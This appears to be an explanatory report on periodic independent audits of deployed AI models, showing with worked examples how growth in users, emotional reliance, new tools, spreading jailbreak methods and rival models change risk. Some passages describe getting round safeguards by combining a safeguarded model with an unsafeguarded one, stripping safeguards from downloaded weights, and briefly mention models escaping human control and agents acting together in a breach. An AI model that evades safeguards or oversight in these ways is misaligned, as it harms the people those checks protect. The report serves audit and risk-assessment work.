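# Periodic third-party audits of deployed AI models as their social and technical setting changes

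## What a recurring audit is and why a test before release is not enough

AI companies usually test a model before they release it, and some also let outside experts test it. A recurring audit is a further check that independent auditors make after release, on a schedule or when something important changes, to see whether the earlier verdict still holds. It may not, because the harm a model does depends only partly on the model. It also depends on who uses it and for what, on the software around it, and on how well everyone else can defend themselves, all of which keep changing after release.

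Providers sometimes change a system after release, but a system can also become riskier or safer without being changed. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that benchmark tests before release give only a narrow view of how a system behaves, because the data it receives shift, users change their habits in response to its outputs, and people find uses for it that nobody planned. Their example of an unplanned use is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016.

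### Models, systems and audits

A model is a trained network, though people often use the word for any chat product. A system is the model together with its prompts, filters, tools, interface and settings. The same model can be used in a homework helper and in a coding agent that runs commands on a company's servers, but these are two systems that can fail in quite different ways. The coding agent also needs a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work through many steps. The deployment setting consists of the users, institutions, tools, other models, defences and rules among which a system operates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats the system rather than the model alone as its subject, because most attempts to model risk have to include the tools, scaffold and interface.

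An evaluation is narrower than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, asking a chatbot a set of dangerous questions and counting how many it answers is an evaluation, while checking a company's statement that it served the same model all year is verification. An audit can contain both, but it has to end in a judgement that other people can rely on. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) describes auditing as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity, assessing it, and communicating the result to stakeholders.

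The judgement needs stated criteria, as shown by the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased because it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness called calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data if nobody has fixed the standard first. Fixed criteria matter even more in a recurring audit, because an auditor who changes the standard between visits will report a change in the system that never happened.

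Repeated audits can also miss serious problems if their criteria are poorly chosen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tested commercial face recognition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that for years the institute didn't measure differences between demographic groups, and so missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men.

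Raji and colleagues also set out the usual classification of audits by who does them. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks that a supplier has kept to the contract. A public agency buying face recognition might do this. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body checks the product, typically against standards fixed in advance. One of their examples is the human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, which Facebook engaged the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility to carry out in 2018.

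That example is a bit awkward, because Facebook chose the assessor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is stricter. It calls an auditor hired by the audited organisation "external" and reserves "third party" for those the organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. A workable definition is that in a third-party audit, a body independent of both the developer and the deployer assesses a system, or claims about it, against stated criteria. A fee from the audited company is a fair reason to doubt the auditor's independence, but does not by itself rule it out.

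Audits also differ in when they happen. A one-off audit assesses a model at one point in time. Auditors repeat a periodic audit at set intervals after release, so they can catch gradual changes that nobody thought to report, but they can miss events between audits. An event-triggered audit starts when a specified change or incident occurs, so it depends on somebody noticing the event and admitting that it qualifies.

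Continuous monitoring is the ongoing, mostly automated collection of data on a system in use. Some authors call this continuous auditing, but a log of refused requests does not show whether the refusal rate is good enough, and someone has to decide what to log. Monitoring can provide data for an audit, but it does not replace one. The terminology is not settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "assurance" rather than "audit" for an ongoing process of improvement, on the ground that "audit" suggests occasional inspections after a failure or under outside pressure.

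### How the proposal took shape

People proposed outside audits of AI developers before they proposed repeating them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving auditors secure access to private information so that they could check a developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. It focused mainly on whether outsiders could trust what a company reported about itself.

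In 2023, Mökander and colleagues divided audits after deployment into snapshot audits, "which occur once or on regular occasions", and continuous audits, which follow performance over time. They argued that snapshots alone cannot give meaningful assurance about large language models, because such models display unexpected capabilities and can in some cases keep learning from new data. The point about learning is weaker for a model served to the public, since, as they note, a model with fixed weights does not update as people use it. The setting around the model still changes, which seems a better reason not to rely on snapshots alone.

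A quarterly audit counts as a snapshot in this scheme. But the paper concludes only that auditing procedures must include "some elements" of continuous work after deployment, which leaves room for periodic audits as long as someone monitors the model between them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggested that developers regularly repeat a lightweight version of their risk assessment on deployed models, "e.g., every 3 months", taking account of new techniques for getting better performance from an existing model. The three-month interval was an example and was not derived from data. The paper also recommended the same light check before any large update, channels for reporting incidents, and the ability to withdraw a model quickly. In a survey of 51 experts that it cites, 97% thought that AI laboratories should continually evaluate their models for dangerous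 capabilities after deployment.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) called "continuous deployment review" the ideal. The developer would keep reassessing safety and could restrict or end a deployment at any time. They argued for continuing after release because nobody can fully anticipate how a model will behave in a complicated environment, and because developers update their models.

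In both papers, the developer does the recurring work. They involve outside experts mainly before release, when reviewing proposed updates, or, in Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, when examining how a company reached a deployment decision that turned out to be recognisably unsafe. Mökander and colleagues wanted independent auditors at every step but left open which institutions would supply them.

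*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combined independence and recurrence in one plan. Brundage and colleagues asked for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", warning that a conclusion that was correct when written may mislead within days or weeks. They wanted each finding to list the assumptions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers reach the system, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would review slow-moving matters periodically, big decisions as they happen, and fast-changing behaviour continuously. Conclusions at the lowest of the plan's four levels of assurance stay useful only briefly.

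The plan acknowledges a central gap: nobody has agreed how large a change must be before an old conclusion needs review. It also covers only the companies that develop the most capable models, not those that build on them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a later paper on fairness audits, argues that these downstream companies cannot rely on a one-time certification because their audit evidence expires whenever the provider changes the model.

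### What a test before release leaves out

How far can a verdict go stale if nobody has altered the model at all? A little arithmetic helps here. For one kind of harm, over a month or a year:

**expected harm = number of uses × share of uses that are hazardous × chance that the system gives harmful help or acts harmfully × chance that outside defences fail × loss per case**

A hazardous use can be a criminal's request or an innocent task in which a mistake would do damage. Outside defences are anything beyond the system that can stop its output from causing harm, such as a bank's fraud checks or a pharmacist who questions a dose. The formula resembles FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a cybersecurity method that Jackson and colleagues describe as splitting risk into how often threats occur, how vulnerable the target is and how large the loss is.

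Before release, testers can estimate one of the five terms, the chance that the system gives harmful help or acts harmfully. They have to forecast or assume the other four. The numbers in this table are invented and describe a system whose model does not change for a year.

| Term | At release | A year later | Where the release figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per month | 10 million | 20 million | Forecast |
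| Hazardous share | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | Assumption |
| Chance of harmful help or action | 2% | 2% | Test |
| Chance that outside defences fail | 10% | 5% | Assumption |
| Loss per case | $50,000 | $50,000 | Assumption |
| Expected harm per month | $100,000 | $300,000 | Product of the above |

At release, a hypothetical AI system has 10 million uses, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The system fails in 20 of these, and outside defences stop 18 of the failures. The other two each cause $50,000 of harm. A year later, uses have doubled and the hazardous share has tripled, so there are 6,000 hazardous uses. The system still fails in 2% of them, which makes 120 failures. The outside defences now miss half as large a share of failures, but six still get through. If the harm per case is unchanged, expected harm has tripled (2 × 3 × ½).

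An auditor who only reran the release test would measure 2% again and report that nothing had changed. The report would be accurate about the system but would badly mislead anyone who read it as a measure of risk. To return expected harm to its original level by changing only the system, the provider would have to cut the 2% to about 0.67%.

Expected harm can also fall. If the outside defences had improved twelvefold instead of twofold, it would have halved despite the extra misuse. Anderljung and colleagues say that a given model may become less risky as society gets better at managing it. A recurring audit could therefore justify loosening a restriction as well as tightening one.

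Companies have some evidence for the other terms and don't merely assume them. A provider can study the logs of its older products, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend releasing a model gradually, so that evidence from small deployments accumulates before large ones. These steps help but don't remove the problem, because the first thousand users of a product may be very different from the next ten million, and however slowly a company releases a model, it can't know how skilled attackers and defenders will be next year.

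Even the term that testers do measure depends on the prompts, tools and effort available to them at the time. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. The 2% in the table might be 4% for someone who knows a technique that the testers did not.

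The formula counts all harm done through the system, including harm that people would have done anyway with a search engine or a rival product. Decisions should usually be based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what people could already do by other means, so an auditor has to subtract that baseline.

The terms also affect one another. If people learn that a system is easy to misuse, more of them will try, and the hazardous share will rise along with the chance of success. If many attacks succeed, banks and software firms will probably respond, and outside defences will fail less often. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler risk models often treat such quantities as independent or only weakly correlated. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative, in which the modeller states how each probability depends on others, but this requires estimating many more numbers.

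Multiplying averages can mislead even when nothing changes. In another invented example, half of the hazardous uses come from novices, who get harmful help 1% of the time and then cause losses of $10,000. The other half come from experts, who get it 3% of the time and then cause losses of $90,000. The averages are 2% and $50,000, which multiply to $1,000 per hazardous use before accounting for outside defences. Calculating the losses for each group separately and then averaging them gives $1,400. Multiplying the averages misses more than a quarter of the harm because the people best at getting round the safeguards (the refusals, filters and usage limits meant to prevent harmful outputs) also do the most damage.

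Some harms can't be identified in any single conversation. Brundage and colleagues list emotional dependence on AI systems among the risks that auditors should cover, and Shevlane and colleagues leave "structural" risks out of their scheme because these depend so heavily on social, political and economic forces outside the model. A person who slowly comes to rely on a chatbot may have several hundred conversations with it in a year. A reviewer might mark none of them as hazardous, and the formula would then give an expected harm of zero.

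## How changes in users and society alter a model's risk

The risk from a model can change while the model stays the same. It may gain more users or different ones, and people may find new uses for it. Users may also come to rely on it, and the institutions around it may get better or worse at catching its failures. Each change affects the risk formula differently, and some are much easier to see than others.

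### More users, and different ones

The number of users is the easiest factor to track. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. At 800 million, these shares come to 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, the figures given in the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

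If ChatGPT grew to 1.2 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.8 million people a week. In the formula, the number of uses would rise by half, and so would expected harm if nothing else changed. A test of how well the model answers a suicidal user would give the same result before and after this growth.

The assumption of a constant share may be wrong, because the next 400 million users may be younger, older or sicker than the first 800 million and may want different things from a chatbot. Every row of this table uses 0.15% for the first 800 million users and an invented share for the newcomers.

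| Share among 400 million newcomers | People showing signs each week | Share of all users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.4 million | 0.12% |
| 0.15% | 1.8 million | 0.15% |
| 0.30% | 2.4 million | 0.20% |

In the last row, the overall hazardous share of uses rises by a third because the user population has changed, although nobody who already used ChatGPT has changed. An auditor could detect this by reporting the rate separately for people who joined in different years. If the total rises while each group's rate stays steady, the mix of users has changed. If the rate rises among people who joined years ago, either the system or their lives have changed, and the auditor has to look further.

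These numbers count people who showed signs of distress, not people whom ChatGPT harmed, and some of the 1.2 million may have received good advice. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If so, the number of poor replies would fall by about half even if the number of users grew by 50% (1.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.53). But OpenAI set the standards and measured the results itself, and the clinicians it used to rate replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

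The reported share also depends heavily on the detector. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, small differences in method can significantly affect the numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 out of a million users are in real danger. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will report about 1,800 people, or 0.18%. If engineers then halve the rate of false alarms, the next report will show about 1,300 people, or 0.13%, and the problem will seem to have shrunk by more than a quarter. An auditor can guard against this by also running the old detector on the new conversations.

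### Reliance that builds up over time

People may also become less careful as they get used to a chatbot. Someone who checks every answer in January may check hardly any by December. Users' scepticism is one of the defences outside the model, so losing it makes those defences more likely to fail. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a system gives bad advice 2% of the time. If users catch half of it, bad advice gets through 1% of the time. If they become less careful and catch only a fifth, that rises to 1.6%.

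Emotional reliance may not show in any single conversation, so researchers have to follow people over time to find it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use. They registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

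On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The study can't show whether chatbots caused either change, because every group used one, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the holidays or the season could explain both. Random assignment supports comparisons between the conditions. At the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, although this advantage faded among heavier users. People who discussed personal topics ended up a little lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

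More worryingly, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, so someone having a bad month may well have talked more because of it. Average use was only about five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

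In the same trial, participants who had used companion chatbots before the study were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT at the end of it. This finding was exploratory and doesn't establish cause. If it holds up, a general assistant that begins to attract users of companion apps could have more dependent users even if its behavior doesn't change.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or, as a control, playing word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, and four weeks later the word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. But with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

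Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning them to stop for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension enforced this by blocking 36 services. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. They also met more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Most participants (84%) said productivity was their most frequent use, so they weren't mainly people with AI companions.

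The result is rather fragile. The researchers planned their sample to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found. By the end of the experiment, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group stood to lose an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. Participants knew whether they had given up AI, and only people willing to do so for $40 a week could join. General well-being and emotional state didn't measurably improve.

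Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the number of minutes people normally spent with AI each day made no difference. If long use is the cause, a chatbot's effect on its users could grow every year as the average user's time with it increases, and a four-week trial at release would miss this. Long use may not be the cause, because early adopters may differ in other ways and researchers can't randomise how long ago people signed up. Long-standing users have also talked to several models, since OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's default model, so an effect of long use would be attributable to the product rather than to any one model.

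*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people for much longer. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after 12 months on average. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who kept up heavy use tended to report lower well-being, and differences in time spent with other people accounted for most of the link. But the researchers measured time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from their friends and turned to a chatbot, rather than the other way round.

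Another 108 people had stopped using Character.AI by the second survey. An audit of only current users would miss them, and they might be the people Character.AI harmed most or the people who got over it most easily. An auditor could instead ask a fixed panel the same questions at every round, including those who stop using the product. Zhao and colleagues add that as non-users become scarce, experiments that introduce people to AI will become harder to run, so experiments that take it away may become increasingly necessary.

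### A new use that spread in days

Loneliness among a model's users may take months to show up, but a new use of the model can spread over a holiday. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on his social network X. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how X users in late 2025 and early 2026 could ask Grok to alter photos of real people with simple text prompts. Some used it to make children in photos appear undressed.

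The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge in sexualised images started on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Citing the *New York Times* and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, it reports at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. X didn't restrict the feature until 8 January.

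According to Computer Weekly, the outside research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December to 1 January that mentioned Grok. Of these, 53% contained people in "minimal attire", most of whom appeared to be women. Most of that period came before Musk's post, so people were probably already using Grok this way, unless most of the posts came at the end.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January in response to reports of the images and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 15 January, Ofcom noted that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026).

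Both the product and its users contributed to this. X had put an image editor inside a social network, where the results could reach an audience at once. Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. The European Commission, quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), is asking whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them. Among users, Musk's post advertised what Grok would do, and every published image probably did too. The two causes are hard to separate, because users could not have made the images in public at such a rate without the feature, and the feature would probably have done far less damage without the craze.

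In the formula, the number of uses and the share of uses that were hazardous both jumped. The loss per case was also high, because Grok published the images instead of showing them only to the person who asked. The chance that Grok would comply with a given request could have stayed the same.

An auditor could have spotted the wave of images by sampling public posts, as AI Forensics did, without X's help. If people had made the same images in private chats, outsiders would have had to wait for the company, a user or a victim to come forward. The audit would also have needed a broad enough scope. Vadlamani and colleagues note that an audit may cover only uses "within reason", and that it isn't clear what this includes. An audit limited to Grok's intended uses might have left these images out.

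### Risk that falls

Society can also reduce the harm from an AI capability without removing the capability. This is often called societal adaptation, a term used in the 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. In the formula, adaptation lowers the chance that outside defences fail, or the loss when they do.

Some institutions have tried to adapt since the Grok episode. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only a few weeks to introduce protections against the spread of deepfakes and illegal intimate images. Vergnolle reports that an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people in photos took effect in the first week of December. If platforms remove such images within minutes, each image does less damage, whichever model produced it. Before concluding that these measures have reduced the risk, an auditor would want to know how quickly platforms take the images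 down and how many victims still find them online weeks later.

A defence that works well against an old problem can also work badly against a new one. Ofcom reports that services which people used to share child abuse images have adopted hash-matching, which recognises copies of images already on a list. Hash-matching does little against a newly generated image until somebody adds it to the list.

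Users can also adapt. In the earlier invented example, if people learned to catch four-fifths of the bad advice instead of half, the share getting through would fall from 1% to 0.4%. The evidence that this happens is thin. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who began with high emotional dependence tended to score lower at the end, but Fang and colleagues warn that this may be regression to the mean, in which extreme scores tend to be less extreme the next time. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks said they used it less afterwards, but among participants who shared their ChatGPT usage data, usage didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

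### Would better foresight have been enough?

A sceptic could say that all of this was foreseeable and that a careful review before release would have made later audits unnecessary.

The sceptic is mostly right about Grok. Tools for undressing people in photos were already a known problem, and Ofcom had already fined one such site for weak age checks. UK law required platforms to update their risk assessments before making significant changes, and the European Commission is investigating X under a similar EU duty. Vergnolle argues that existing EU rules should have helped prevent the scandal. X needed to stop Grok from making these images, which didn't require predicting how many people would ask for them. A tester could have checked in an afternoon whether Grok would make them, and an outside audit triggered by the launch of the image feature might have forced somebody to run that check.

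The mental health risks were only partly foreseeable. OpenAI had long included suicide and self-harm in its standard safety tests, but it did not announce that it would add emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies until October 2025, seven months after its own researchers had helped publish a trial that measured dependence on ChatGPT. With better foresight, OpenAI could have added these tests sooner, but it could not have predicted the 0.15% figure. Health surveys might have suggested how many users were suicidal, but not how many of them would tell a chatbot.

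Reliance is the hardest risk to assess before release. Anyone could have guessed that some people would grow attached to a chatbot, but not how many would or whether they would end up worse off. Zhang and colleagues followed their participants for a year, and a company is unlikely to delay a model that long to run such a study.

Recurring audits would at least reach people who have used a chatbot for years, but they would need a large sample to detect small differences. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 3,100 people, roughly five times as many as Zhao and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they found.

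## How new tools, attack methods and other models alter a model's risk

People keep building software around a model after its release, which may let the same model do things it couldn't do before. Attackers learn how to get around its safeguards. Other companies release models that people can use alongside it or instead of it.

### Better software around the same model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of techniques that improve a model after its initial training: giving the model tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, building scaffolds, generating many answers and choosing the best, and fine-tuning (a small amount of extra training) on better data.

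Researchers had measured these techniques on different tests, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique:

**compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to match the improved model ÷ training compute of the original model**

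Toolformer was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, tool use therefore improved the small model as much as a more than 20-fold increase in its training compute would have.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For a model like GPT-4, whose training compute cost around $50 million by the paper's estimate, that would be less than $500,000. Far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one, although some techniques made each answer 100 times more expensive to produce.

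The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and don't have high confidence in any single figure. A gain of 5 on one test doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute, because a tool such as a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic.

Some of the largest gains came from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Other techniques leave the weights unchanged. Showing the model a few solved examples gave a gain above 26 on one set of language tests, and an agent scaffold gave a gain above 10 on a coding test, at about 80 times the running cost. These figures describe models from 2023 or earlier. Many current models reason step by step without a special prompt, so the same techniques may add much less today.

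### One model with two very different scores

A more recent measurement comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out without instructions. People can solve all of the games. Researchers test a model by connecting it to the games through a harness, a scaffold built for testing.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, under two harnesses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness used OpenAI's own context management, which retains the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management.

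| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with OpenAI's context management than at the highest setting without it. The better runs were also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000.

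An auditor who had tested Astra only with the standard harness would have reported a weakness that largely disappeared when the model could remember its own reasoning. ARC Prize published both results together, so the difference reflects the test configuration rather than improvement in the model over time.

An auditor may test a model in a weaker configuration than the one customers already use. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an experiment on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after OpenAI switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar pattern in runs with Astra.

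Outsiders can also build the better software. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's test. The Strands Agents run may not have used the same games. If its claim is even roughly right, a company with no access to the model's weights more than tripled the model's score.

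Models can now write some of their own scaffolding. Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for each game when ARC Prize let it run code. An auditor who wants to know what scaffolds people might build next year may have to consider what the model can already build for itself.

Changing the harness between tests can also create a false trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like improvement was 55 percentage points, not 92. An auditor who reruns old tests with new tools needs to separate the effect of the tools from changes in the model.

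These game scores don't measure danger. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. A scaffold that helps a model keep track of a long game might also help it keep track of a long cyberattack, but the gain might not be the same size. If a system gives harmful help 2% of the time, multiplying that by the ratio of the game scores (99.9/62.7) doesn't show that better software would raise it to 3.2%. Anyone seeking harmful help also has to get past refusals and filters, which don't exist in a puzzle game.

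### Leaving room for tools that don't exist yet

Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protections applied before a model reaches the level of ability that its developer considers dangerous. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer, measured by how much further a model could scale before reaching a dangerous threshold.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the company replaced the number with more general requirements in October 2024, because evaluation science wasn't advanced enough to predict confidently how large a buffer to require. Six also looks small compared with the gains Davidson and colleagues found. The two figures measure roughly similar things, so one good technique could have used up the whole buffer, at least on some tasks.

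Companies can also fail to use existing techniques. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic methods, such as asking the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026). The company still believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because scaffolds and prompting methods improve. This seems sensible, but a lower bound doesn't show how far the model's real abilities exceed the test result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that company frameworks differ in the buffers they leave between test results and danger thresholds.

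### Safeguards and attack knowledge

A model's safeguards can become less effective even if nobody changes them, because copying a way around a filter usually takes much less skill than finding one. Once someone publishes a method that works, many people who could not have found it themselves can try it, alone or combined with older methods.

Suppose, hypothetically, that 1% of the people who make hazardous requests know an attack method that works half the time, and that the system refuses everyone else. It then gives harmful help in 0.5% of cases. If 10% know such a method a year later, the rate rises to 5%. To get back to 0.5%, the provider would have to cut the methods' success rate from 50% to 5%.

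Providers do respond to new attacks. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to update its filters regularly with attacks found through monitoring, outside testers and rewards for people who report weaknesses, and to retrain the filters quickly after a new attack appeared. In its current policy, it promises to keep its protections at least as robust over time, but does not guarantee that they will withstand attackers who keep adapting.

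The success rate of attacks can rise or fall over time, so an auditor has to choose them with care. If the auditor reruns last year's attacks and the system now blocks nearly all of them, the provider may have made its filters much stronger in general, or it may have trained them on exactly those attacks while newer ones still get through. To find out which, the auditor needs to include some attacks that the provider hasn't seen.

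Patching only works while the provider controls the system. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider can't update their copies, and users can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. For these models, an auditor should probably assume that a publicly defeated safeguard will stay defeated.

### Other models as partners

Another company's model can supply an ability that the audited model lacks or refuses to use. Someone might give the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a harmful project to a capable model with strict safeguards, and the obviously harmful parts to a weaker model with none.

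Suppose a hypothetical project has two stages. The audited model succeeds at the first stage 90% of the time and always refuses to help with the second. A weaker model can't do the first stage at all but succeeds at the second 60% of the time. Each model alone would score zero on the whole project, but someone who used both would succeed 54% of the time. If the weaker model came out six months after the audit, the auditor's finding of zero would have been correct at the time but would now be badly out of date.

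Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, think two risky models would probably give bad actors some extra benefit when used together. It's hard to know which combinations to test, because twenty popular models make 190 pairs, even before counting groups of three or different scaffolds. An auditor could narrow the list by identifying the tasks the audited model fails at, then looking for new models that are good at them.

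Models can also interact directly as agents, including with copies of themselves. A group of agents can behave differently from a single agent, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, so a test of one agent may miss what a group would do.

Williams and colleagues point out that if one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double that chance. This assumes the models act separately. The chance could be higher if they exchange code or strategies, or lower if one monitors the other, so an auditor can't calculate a group's risk by adding up the risks of its members.

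### Other models as substitutes

If a rival model offers the same help as the audited one, withdrawing the audited model would prevent less harm, though that model itself is no safer.

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to some baseline. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of fraud every year, and 10 succeed without AI. After a company releases a model, 30 succeed, so the model's marginal risk is 20 successful frauds a year.

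A rival now releases an equally helpful model. If the first company withdrew its own, most of the fraudsters would switch to the rival's, and 28 frauds a year would still succeed. The first model's marginal risk has therefore fallen from 20 frauds a year to 2, although there are still 30 frauds a year and the model complies with fraudsters' requests just as often.

The answer depends on the baseline. Williams and colleagues list several, including unaided human performance, the AI models available in an earlier year, the company's previous model and a competitor's model. In the example, a comparison with a world without AI would still give 20.

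### Should a rival's release count?

The argument for considering rival models when assessing a model's risk is that a company should answer only for the risk it adds. If equally dangerous help is available elsewhere, stricter safeguards may inconvenience honest customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic argues more broadly in its policy that if a careful company stopped developing models while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

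Critics answer that if the baseline rises with every release, total risk can grow without limit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release passes if it adds no more than five successful frauds a year to what was already possible, and that each new model adds four.

| Release | Frauds before | Frauds after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
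| Second | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Fifth | 26 | 30 | 4 | 20 |
| Tenth | 46 | 50 | 4 | 40 |

Every model passes, but fraud has increased fivefold. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. If the limit of five applied to the total since the start, only the first release would pass.

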